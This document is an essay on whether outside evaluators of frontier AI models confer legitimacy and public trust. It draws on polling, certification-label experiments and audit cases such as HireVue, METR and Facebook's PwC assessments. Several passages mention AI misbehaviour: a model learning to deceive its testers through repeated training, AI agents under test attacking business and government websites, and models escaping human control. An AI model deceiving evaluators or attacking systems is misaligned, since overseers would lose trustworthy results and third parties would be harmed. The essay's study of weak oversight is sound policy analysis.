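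Cost-benefit analysis will not settle the matter either. Suppose "severe harm" here means 1,000 deaths, so that the expected loss is ten lives, and the model will probably save 50 lives by speeding up medical research. On a simple count, the release is worthwhile. An opponent could accept all these figures and object that the people who might die are not the people who would be saved. Another might say that the expected loss of ten lives understates how bad it would be to lose 1,000 people in one disaster. A third might point out that six more months of work would cut the risk to 0.2 per cent. This last objection has a basis in established practice, since companies in many safety-critical industries must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is below the upper limit. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis copes badly with high uncertainty and with harms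 that nobody can quantify.

The figure also covers only one developer. If five companies each took an independent 1 per cent risk of causing severe harm in the same year, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would be about 4.9 per cent. Outside evaluators could confirm that each company's estimate was accurate without anyone having decided that 4.9 per cent was tolerable. Developers can make this worse by measuring a new model's risk against models already on the market, because each release then seems to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

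If an elected legislature had set a limit of 0.1 per cent before the developer built the model, the same evaluation would mean that the developer could not release the model until it had cut the risk to a tenth of its present level. If the legislature had chosen 2 per cent, the developer could release the model, and people who disliked that would have a complaint against their representatives. The evaluator's work is the same in every case, but its bearing on legitimacy depends on whether someone with the authority to set a limit has done so.

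Measuring risk and deciding what to do about it are not fully separate in practice, because an evaluator has to choose which harms to look for and how much margin to leave for error, and both choices involve values. A reviewer who checked Anthropic's August report on its own terms would have accepted its omission of cyberattacks. Even a careful technical body can overlook a harm that falls mainly on other people. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups. The testers were competent to measure them, but did so only after an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, helped bring about the change. It then emerged that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

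### Whom do evaluators represent?

If developers lack the right to decide for the public, it is not obvious why adding evaluators would help, because nobody elected the evaluators either. There are few of them, and critics note that they often share funders and career paths with the people they assess. These ties are also a conflict of interest, which is a separate problem. A few specialists at a company and a few at a non-profit could agree completely about a risk that most people would refuse.

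For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms. They also surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and interviewed ten leading figures. Citing earlier research, they observe that many AI audits are mainly quantitative and leave out relevant stakeholders. They recommend that the people most likely to be harmed take part directly in audits. They also note that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the industry-backed Partnership on AI in 2020 because civil society's role there was shrinking. The Eticas Foundation similarly complains that most proposals for external audits provide roles only for the auditor and the developer.

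Most of this criticism concerns systems that screen job applicants or identify faces, where it is fairly clear who might suffer. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers listen more to the police who use it than to residents of the neighbourhoods where it is used. An auditor could invite those residents to help. A pandemic or a model that escapes human control would affect nearly everyone, so there is no comparable group to invite. The objection still holds for such risks, but the remedy has to work for whole populations.

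Evaluators can fairly answer that they do not claim to represent anyone. Nobody elects air-crash investigators either, and few people think their findings are illegitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, partly supports them. Raz held that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Someone who wants to avoid a pandemic does well to defer to a specialist on whether a model could help cause one. The argument is much weaker when the question is how much danger to accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software, because people differ about that and a specialist in testing models has no special knowledge of what their answer should be.

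Evaluators can be legitimate fact-finders if someone else has the authority to decide, but the public also has to receive their findings. A confidential review may make a developer more careful, but voters cannot use it and legislators may never see it. If the review is published, newspapers can question the company's tolerance for risk and a parliament can overrule it. A better review process can therefore indirectly strengthen public input, provided that some institution can act on the findings.

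An elected body can also give evaluators a mandate, as legislatures do for aviation and medicines regulators. The evaluators then apply a standard that voters can change by electing different representatives, so it matters less that nobody voted for the evaluators. For legitimacy, it is important that the mandate covers the standard as well as the testing, because a law that required outside testing but let each developer choose its own level of acceptable risk would still leave the decision to developers.

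### Asking the public where the limit should be

The remaining reply is to give people a part in setting the thresholds. Experts seem open to the idea. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to say whether they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The options included expert opinion, the limits used in other industries and the public's preferences.

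*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites another expert survey, in which 51 to 78 per cent of respondents wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk. That would take the decision away from the companies, but a "third party" could be another committee of specialists. These surveys also record experts' views on sharing power, which are weaker evidence than the public's own views would be. Schuett and colleagues ran an open consultation alongside their survey, but its participants were self-selected.

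At least one exercise has asked a representative group. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran it in 2023 with OpenAI, which its *AI Risk Prioritization* calls a "committed audience". According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), 1,000 demographically representative Americans spent two weeks comparing pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and they could add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. An expert questionnaire with a fixed list of answers would have missed those top concerns. The full report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, found that participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks, and it recommended permanent forums for public input that have some power.

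The exercise shows that ordinary people can contribute usefully on AI risk at modest scale and speed. But it did not cover how much risk they would accept, and even a committed audience is free to disregard their answer. In Schmidt's terms this is consultation, which belongs to throughput. It would become input if the result bound someone, for example if a legislature had to adopt a citizens' panel's threshold or explain to voters why it had not.

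Members of such a panel would not need to know how to test a model. They could say which harms matter most to them, how much risk they would tolerate for what benefit, and how much delay they would accept for more safety. Evaluators would then measure the model against those answers. This may be the harder task, since the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey warned that reliable methods for estimating these risks are lacking. If nobody can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one, choosing between them has little practical effect, and the panel would do better to set conditions an evaluator can verify.

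National borders also limit the legitimacy of a developer's decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one, so the two could reasonably choose different risk limits. A model released in California may put people in both countries at risk. A vote in Congress, or a panel of 1,000 Americans, could give the developer a mandate from its own country, but a farmer in Bangladesh would have no more say than before.

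## Does outside testing raise public confidence?

The trust argument for outside testing depends on three claims: that the public wants it, that it would make people more confident in developers, and that a thorough check would raise confidence more than a weak one. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want outsiders to test powerful AI models. The second claim is less certain, because experiments with labels on AI products have given mixed results. Nobody appears to have tested the third claim for frontier models.

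### Do people want outside testing?

YouGov polled 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 77 per cent agreed, 57 per cent strongly, that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and to provide a detailed plan for preventing harm (margin of error 3.4 points). This is strong support for compulsory testing, but the statement did not specify who should do it, so a developer that tested its own models and wrote a plan would comply. The statement also combined two demands, so someone who cared only about the plan had reason to agree.

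Gallup asked who should test AI systems in a national survey in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological position. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 per cent of adults said independent experts should test the systems before release, 48 per cent named the government and 37 per cent named each company. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to 157 per cent, and at least 20 per cent must have chosen both independent experts and the government. People were more willing to let each company test its own systems than write its own rules, which only 16 per cent thought it should be allowed to do.

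Brundage and colleagues cite Gallup polling as evidence that Americans prefer independent evaluation to self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. They add that growing scepticism about corporate "safety-washing" has created a demand for outside validation that auditing can directly address. The polling supports the claim about preferences, but the claim that audits would satisfy sceptics is a prediction that polls about hypothetical audits cannot confirm.

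Support looked higher still in 2026, when pollsters asked people to accept or reject a requirement. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the polling firm's 18–19 June survey of 1,690 US adults. In it, 89 per cent supported compulsory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. In a later Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's Arabic-language news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

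Majorities in both parties also support AI safety rules. In Gallup's survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, also found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards, although the institute is an advocacy group with an interest in that result.

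These majorities probably overstate how firmly people support outside review. In Verasight's poll, 89 per cent supported it and 11 per cent opposed it, which suggests that respondents had no "not sure" option. Many chose such an option on questions that offered one. When asked whether the US government or Anthropic was the better judge of a particular model's safety, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the same month, 68 per cent of the 3,152 adults in a Gallup (2026) survey described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. People can feel well informed about AI and approve of outside review without following the disputes that a reviewer would have to settle.

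Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification organisations (private evaluators that a government licenses or recognises), has asked repeatedly about trust in experts, companies and government. Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 people in late August and early September 2025, and Fathom's *New Poll* (2026) reports a further survey the following April. The wording of the question affects the answers a great deal:

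| Poll | What people judged | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 72% | 48% | 37% (each company) |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 56% | 35% (federal) | 50% |
| Fathom, 2026 | Whom they trust to lead the AI transition | 71% | 51% (agencies), 37% (elected officials) | 61% |
| Verasight, 2026 | Whom they trust more to judge a model's safety | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

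Independent experts ranked first in every poll that offered them as an option. Government ranked above companies when the question was about testing or judging safety, but below them when it was about governing or leading. Fathom says that trust in experts is growing, and its figure rose by 15 points between these two surveys. But trust in companies also rose, by 11 points, and Fathom changed the question, so much of the apparent growth could come from the new wording. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with Fathom's 61 per cent unless people see "leaders of AI companies" and "tech companies" as very different. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which draws on a September survey of 2,051 adults, also reports that people tend to doubt that companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves.

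Fathom designed its 2026 questions to test whether people would still support verification after hearing about its drawbacks, and 86 per cent called it important "even if it slows innovation". Fathom favours licensed evaluators, which is a reason for caution, but Quinnipiac got almost the same figure from a similar question. Neither pollster asked about drawbacks that would affect respondents personally. People give up nothing by accepting slower innovation in a survey, and they may answer differently when the delay affects a medical tool or their employer.

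The public's main worries also differ from the risks that frontier evaluators usually test. When Carnegie's respondents picked the AI risks that concerned them most, 72 per cent included invasion of privacy, 65 per cent spam or fraud, 56 per cent loss of human control, and 38 per cent help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Klaus and colleagues note that the low figure for weapons may reflect low awareness. Even so, an evaluator who confirmed that a model was unlikely to help build a weapon would not address privacy, the respondents' most common concern.

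### Does news of an outside check raise confidence?

The closest experimental evidence comes from research on certification labels, which tell consumers that a product has passed an audit. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-matched sample of 302. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label that companies apply for voluntarily. Outside auditors check the product against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then reviews their report, and the company must correct any faults before it receives the label.

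The researchers described six uses of AI, three with low stakes (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three with high stakes (diagnosing illness, approving loans and hiring staff). The same people judged AI with and without the label. The label increased both trust and willingness to use the system, and the increases were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The effect held for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses and was stronger for the high-stakes ones.

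That result supports the trust argument, though the design probably exaggerated the label's effect. Participants rated a system, saw the label and rated the system again, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The systems were also hypothetical. Scharowski and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work proposing that people behave in such scenarios much as they do in real life. Using hypothetical systems also let them control for differences in people's experience with real products. Finally, the experiment tested only the effect of passing an audit. A company that fails has no label, and neither does one that never applied, so the results cannot show whether a bad finding would lower confidence.

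Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. The label eased their worries about privacy and data protection more readily than their doubts about a model's performance. They also found words such as "fairness" ambiguous. A rating of "low" catastrophic risk is at least as ambiguous, and none of the label's four categories covers catastrophe.

A later online experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. The researchers pre-registered their plans, which left them less room to pick out favourable results afterwards. Trust seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

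The two studies can be reconciled. Scharowski and colleagues describe certifiers as "trust surrogates", because people who rely on a label trust the certifier in place of the AI. A label should then do little for people who do not trust the certifier, which is roughly what Wischnewski and colleagues found. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to trust both institutions and machines. Ruling this out would require an experiment that changed people's opinion of the certifier and then measured the effect on their trust in the AI.

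Other experiments with certification labels have also found that labels increase trust, and some evidence suggests that seeing a labelled system makes people trust unlabelled ones less. The type of certifier seems to matter too, as consumers tend to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. Approving of a certifier is not the same as trusting the product, but this preference suggests that people notice an evaluator's likely motives when someone points them out.

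Interviews suggest why the effect is limited. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many interviewees liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels, and one thought that approval by professionals would create trust. But interviewees also made 20 remarks that were sceptical of AI in general and eight that were sceptical of regulation. Someone who objects to AI as such, or who expects regulators to fail, has little reason to change their mind because a product passed a test.

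No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing an external review of a frontier developer's risk report changes the public's confidence. Judging from the label studies, METR's name alone may do as little to raise confidence as an unfamiliar seal, because most people have probably never heard of it. Journalists, politicians or professional bodies that people already trust might have more influence if they read the review and passed on its conclusions.

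An experiment on frontier risk would also need a different outcome measure from research on labels, which usually tests willingness to use the product. Avoiding a model doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe, so it would be more useful to ask whether people accept the decision to release the model and whether an outside finding changes what they want their representatives to do about it.

Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults in spring 2026, in which 51 per cent used AI tools for research, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Trust in AI-generated information hardly moved over the same period, and only 21 per cent said they could trust it most of the time or almost always. People evidently use AI for reasons other than trust, such as convenience or pressure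 at work. A developer therefore can't take growing use of its models as a sign of public confidence, and an outside check that did raise confidence might leave use unchanged.

Opinion polls from before and after an event are not much help either. In the spring poll, 55 per cent of people thought AI did more harm than good in daily life. In Quinnipiac's later poll, reported by El Balad, 53 per cent expected more harm than benefit, a difference well within the margin of error. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, AI agents under test attacked business and government websites during 2026, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation. The attacks could have lowered confidence while the promises raised it, or most people may have noticed neither, and national averages cannot show which happened.

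### Does confidence follow the quality of the check?

People say they prefer independent evaluators, but they may not be able to tell which evaluators are independent. When a survey offers "independent experts" as an answer, respondents don't have to make that difficult judgement. Outside a survey, people see an organisation's name and perhaps a sentence in a news story, and must work out for themselves who paid, what the evaluator saw and whether the developer approved the text.

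Scharowski and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people judge such signals by rules of thumb. If the rule is "an outside body approved it, so it is probably safe", a week's work with the public version of a model could produce as much confidence as six months inside the company. They compare certification labels with nutrition labels, which give shoppers simplified facts about a food's contents. A certification label mostly shows that a product met a standard, and a shopper who doesn't know the standard can't tell whether it is strict. They also cite evidence from consumer research that labels make people trust a product more, but this doesn't show that shoppers can distinguish a careful certifier from a careless one.

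No published experiment on frontier AI appears to have given people the same favourable verdict while varying what it told them about who paid the evaluator or how much access it had. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell all participants that a developer rates its risk as "low" and that an evaluator agrees. They would tell one randomly chosen group that the developer had selected and paid the evaluator and had approved its report. They would tell another that the money came from a common fund, that the evaluator had seen internal records and that it could publish whatever it liked. Each participant would then say how likely the developer's claim was to be true.

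The worked example earlier gives a benchmark, since a pass from the independent evaluator left the reader 15 points more confident than a pass from the captured one. The number of people needed in each group to detect such a gap is roughly

*15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²*

for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual level of significance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, 44 people per group would be enough. If people drew only half the distinction they should, the study would need about 175 per group. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in total, so the cost is no great obstacle.

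A useful version of the experiment would include unfavourable verdicts as well as favourable ones. It would also need a third group that could look up the evaluator's funding and access but was not shown them. That is closer to how people encounter such claims, and people who reason well about what they are told may still not look up these details.

If confidence rose 15 points more for the independent evaluator than for the other, developers would have a commercial reason to accept strict scrutiny. If it rose equally for both, much of the public's new confidence would be misplaced, and a developer that only wanted to be believed could choose whichever evaluator was cheapest and least likely to object.

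## How can outside evaluators become reputational cover?

Outside evaluators become reputational cover when a developer uses their names or findings to appear safer than the evidence warrants. Critics call this audit-washing when the developer presents the evaluation as an audit. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argued in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a poorly designed audit can give false assurance that a company obeys laws and norms, and so protect the practices it should have exposed.

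The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its systems for controlling that work, and the organisation learns to produce the records they look for. On his account, the resulting audits can reassure everyone involved without telling them much about the work itself, even if nobody lies.

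In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful", partly because they can lead to complacency. If a model fails a test, its developer can train it until it passes, but clever prompting or further training may bring the dangerous behaviour back. Repeated training against simple tests might even teach a model to deceive its testers, although Manheim and colleagues say it is unclear how far this will happen.

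In the earlier worked example, a reader who mistakes the captured evaluator for the independent one is 91 per cent confident in a claim that passes, when only 76 per cent is justified, an excess of 15 points. That reader expects about 9 per cent of the claims that pass to be false, when the true figure is 24 per cent. The same mistake leaves a sceptic who started at 30 per cent overconfident by 29 points.

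### A narrow check reported as a general verdict

HireVue sells software that employers use to score job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, the company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of one HireVue product, the ready-made assessments that employers give to people at the start of their careers. It does not cover the assessments that HireVue tailors to a client, for example to predict a candidate's future sales. The report itself says that the audit was not comprehensive and that this use was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

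The fairness finding is also narrower than it sounds. It relies heavily on a US guideline that compares groups' pass rates. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, above the guideline's threshold of 0.8. HireVue checked its assessments this way for race, ethnicity, gender and age, but it considered disability and religion only where its customers had the data.

The main finding in ORCAA's report is "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". When HireVue (2021) quoted this sentence in a press release that January, it replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", which made a finding about the assessments ORCAA had examined read like one about everything the company sold. In the next sentence of the release, HireVue said what ORCAA had audited but called the case "representative", which ORCAA had declined to do in its report.

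In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue responded that it had published the report, that the release had specified the scenario, and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single case. HireVue also said this case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says that HireVue misrepresented the audit and placed it behind a non-disclosure agreement, and that the auditors worked from documents without analysing HireVue's data or evaluating its models directly. The two sides disagree about how open HireVue was with the report, but anyone can compare the release with the report, and the critics are right to dispute the word "representative".

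In April 2021, HireVue announced a second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, under the headline "Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments" (HireVue, 2021). The auditor's conclusion was favourable but more guarded than the headline. The auditor found that HireVue generally reached or exceeded industry standards, and found no weakness that "critically" undermined its approach.

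A frontier developer could easily make a narrow outside evaluation sound like a broad one. Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks testing whether one version of a model helps with one step in making a biological weapon, and finds that the model helps little. If the developer then says that "independent experts tested our model and found no serious risk," it leaves out that the test covered only one version and one step, and lasted only two weeks. It also leaves out the dangers the evaluator did not look for, such as sabotage inside the company.

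### A collaboration mistaken for an audit

A developer may gain credit for an audit that nobody carried out. Some people came to think of METR as an auditor because of its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which METR's list of assessments dates to March 2023. METR replied in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that had provided no meaningful oversight.

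METR's reasons were that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would influence the decision to release a model, and it lacked the access a proper evaluation required.

OpenAI had disclosed much of this in GPT-4's system card. The testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model for particular tasks and never had the final version. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, which mattered for the abilities they were testing. According to the card, a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model.

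This is weaker evidence of audit-washing than the HireVue case, because OpenAI published the main technical caveats itself and METR did not accuse either company of misdescribing the work. But it shows that caveats in a technical document may not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. Few people read system cards, and they can easily remember "outside experts tested it for dangerous abilities" as "outside experts cleared it".

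People in the field don't agree on what "audit" means, which makes such mistakes more likely. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) quotes Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity launched a certification course in AI auditing. He said that the reports on HireVue and on Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, were "a consulting gig" and not audits. Brookings, by contrast, considers the Pymetrics audit much more thorough than the HireVue one, which it suggests might count only as a case study or review under clear standards.

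### Confidentiality that hides bad results

The Markup reported in 2021 that non-disclosure agreements almost always covered reports on algorithm audits. Manheim and colleagues accept confidentiality in exchange for better access, and even favour placing evaluators inside companies. But they insist that the confidentiality agreements be public, so that readers know what an evaluator may be unable to say. They concede that an evaluator negotiating alone will struggle to get a company to agree to this. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends a legal duty to disclose the key parts of audit findings.

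Even an honest evaluation can mislead if the developer hides other results. Suppose a developer commissions three independent evaluators like those in the worked example, each of whom passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If any of them passes the claim, the developer publishes one pass and doesn't mention the other results. A true claim will earn at least one pass 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1³). A false claim will earn at least one 48.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20 per cent for a single check.

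A reader who knows about this practice should therefore be about 83 per cent confident after the published pass, while one who assumes there was only one check will be 91 per cent confident. The gap grows with the number of attempts. If the developer commissioned ten checks, a published pass would justify only 72 per cent confidence, barely more than the reader had at the start.

The full results could be far more informative than the published one:

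| What the reader learns about three independent checks | Warranted belief (start: 70%) |
|---|---|
| All three passed | 99.5% |
| Two passed, one failed | 86% |
| One passed, two failed | 14% |
| At least one passed, other results withheld | 83% |

In the third row, the developer could publish a truthful and competent report from an independent evaluator while its own files showed that the claim was probably false. The calculation assumes that the evaluators err independently. If they all use the same tests and miss the same faults, repeated attempts do less to help a false claim pass, and the published pass loses less of its value.

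A developer can get this effect without suppressing a whole report, by withdrawing from an evaluation before it ends. In METR's 2026 pilot with four frontier developers, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. An evaluation that offers this right gives a company with bad results a way out that a company with good results has no reason to use.

An outside evaluation can also protect a developer's reputation if the final report omits weaknesses that the evaluator found and the developer then fixed. The model is safer, but readers don't learn that the developer had missed these problems, which would help them judge how many others it may have missed. Manheim and colleagues want evaluators to report failures even after the developer has corrected them. They compare this with financial auditing, where a company that has misled its auditor can't restore confidence in its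 other statements by correcting one of them.

Such a rule might lead developers to show evaluators less, and it would need an exception for details that could help an attacker. An evaluator could still publish how many faults it found and how serious they were, without explaining how to exploit them.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that selects its own evaluator can get a favourable verdict without bribing or pressuring anyone. Suppose 70 per cent of a developer's claims are true, and it can choose among five evaluators who all report their findings honestly but differ in how strict they are. Each passes 90 per cent of true claims, but they pass 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of false ones. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, readers could be about 85 per cent confident that a claim that passed was true. If the developer always hired the most lenient evaluator,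 they could be only 75 per cent confident.

Competition for clients can also drive strict evaluators out of the market over time. Brookings argues that auditors who depend on clients for income may care about reputation and professional standards, but that the need to sell their services will decide which of them survive. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review her findings before publication. If a less strict firm accepts the same job, her refusal protects her reputation, but the public still gets a weaker audit.

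Some companies prefer to have no auditor. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared she would find a problem the company could not fix, and the company could then no longer claim ignorance. Voluntary auditing therefore tends to leave out both the companies that expect bad findings and the evaluators most likely to report them.

The Pymetrics audit shows that a company can accept stricter terms. According to Brookings, researchers at Northeastern University examined seven of the company's models, some chosen at random, without telling Pymetrics beforehand how they would examine them. Pymetrics paid them through a grant before they delivered the results, and they kept the right to report publicly on the audit. Payment alone therefore doesn't make an evaluator captured. The researchers also had other sources of income, whereas ORCAA was a business that depended on such contracts.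 Two audits are too few to tell how much of the difference in quality came from this difference in income.

### Testing in place of regulation

Outside testing can also reduce pressure for public supervision. A developer may tell lawmakers that independent experts already examine its models, and lawmakers may be glad to leave a difficult technical job to someone else. Facebook's experience shows that this can happen even when the law requires the outside check.

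In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In its first report, PwC (2013) concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" over the 180 days to 11 February 2013. PwC (2017) gave the same opinion for the two years to 11 February 2017.

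By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, the figure given by EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained the assessments through a public-records request. Reports differ on whether this happened during the two years that PwC examined. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) says it did, while the Daily Herald says only that it may have. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* says Facebook learned of the breach in late 2015, well inside the period, and that nobody knows whether it told PwC.

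PwC's opinion may still have been accurate as a judgement of Facebook's controls against the privacy programme that Facebook's management had described. According to correspondence in records released by EPIC (2018), the programme had nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC questioned staff, observed procedures and inspected documents, but it did not examine whether Facebook complied with privacy law or had interpreted it correctly. Facebook could in principle have operated every control as described and still lost users' data in a way that none of the controls adequately covered.

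This is close to what Power described. PwC examined a system of controls, and readers could easily mistake its favourable opinion for a statement about whether users' data was safe. A check of an AI developer's compliance with its own safety framework has the same weakness.

The public had little chance to notice because the 54-page copy of the 2017 assessment that EPIC first obtained was heavily redacted. According to the Daily Herald, the redactions obscured what PwC had studied. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". The FTC had legal authority over Facebook and received PwC's reports, but even a regulator in that position can come to rely on a private firm's opinion instead of examining the company itself.

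Manheim and colleagues see a similar danger in the Frontier Model Forum. They praise the attempt to ensure that standards exist, but warn that it could leave the industry in control of their content. Raji and colleagues, who surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold algorithm developers accountable. None of this proves that voluntary testing has caused a legislature to drop an AI bill. That effect would be hard to isolate because lawmakers have many other reasons not to act.

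### What a limited check can still do

Even the HireVue audit found a fault that mattered to job candidates. HireVue's software sent about 5 per cent of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough such answers, began scoring them automatically, and reported that the gap had closed.

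ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made the repairs, so this success also has a caveat. Still, the audit led to a misleading press release from HireVue, but it also made the process more consistent for some candidates. Critics who call such work theatre overlook that benefit.

Apollo Research audits AI models itself, so it has an interest in defending audits, but its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* names false confidence and "safety washing" among their risks. The paper argues that an audit is still worthwhile if it misses some flaws, because removing others reduces the danger. Several different checks also make it less likely that a serious problem will get past all of them.

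This reply is right about safety, but it does less to support public trust. An evaluator who finds three faults and helps repair them has made the model safer, but the public still doesn't know how many faults remain.

Without even a limited outside check, a company may disclose nothing. Brookings recalls that Amazon found its CV-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. A Reuters reporter uncovered this a few years later. By comparison, even HireVue's audit made the company slightly more open.

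Defenders of outside evaluation also argue that evaluators have reputations to protect, and some clearly act to protect them. METR corrected a flattering misunderstanding about itself, and Liz O'Sullivan of the monitoring company Arthur publicly criticised HireVue for turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral". But confidentiality can stop evaluators from speaking publicly. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit, so readers had to compare the documents themselves to judge whether the press release was fair.

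Concern for reputation best keeps evaluators careful when their mistakes come to light. Brookings gives the example of Ernst & Young, which suffered badly after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Biased algorithms seldom expose their auditors this way, because they harm scattered individuals who may never learn why an employer rejected them. AI catastrophes are rare, so a careless evaluator can keep a clean record, just as a careless developer can. An evaluator that wrongly approved ten models, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing visibly within a year, would have an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of finishing the year with its reputation intact.

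The remaining reply is that evaluators learn by doing the work, and that refusing imperfect terms would have kept them out altogether. METR's history gives this some support. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a long series of assessments, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for them, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. In 2023 it had no right to disclose its findings, but for its 2026 pilot it sent the companies a draft a week before publication and did not ask for their approval.

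The terms still had gaps. Companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the redactions to an earlier report, which OpenAI had reviewed before publication, had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He said such a review was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A developer that cited the report as proof of independent oversight would therefore be claiming more than its evaluator did.

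### When a weak check is worse than none

A weak outside check does little harm if readers know how weak it is. They can raise their confidence in a risk assessment slightly, for example from 70 to 76 per cent, and keep asking for a better check. It becomes harmful when readers mistake it for a strong check and no longer ask for a better one.

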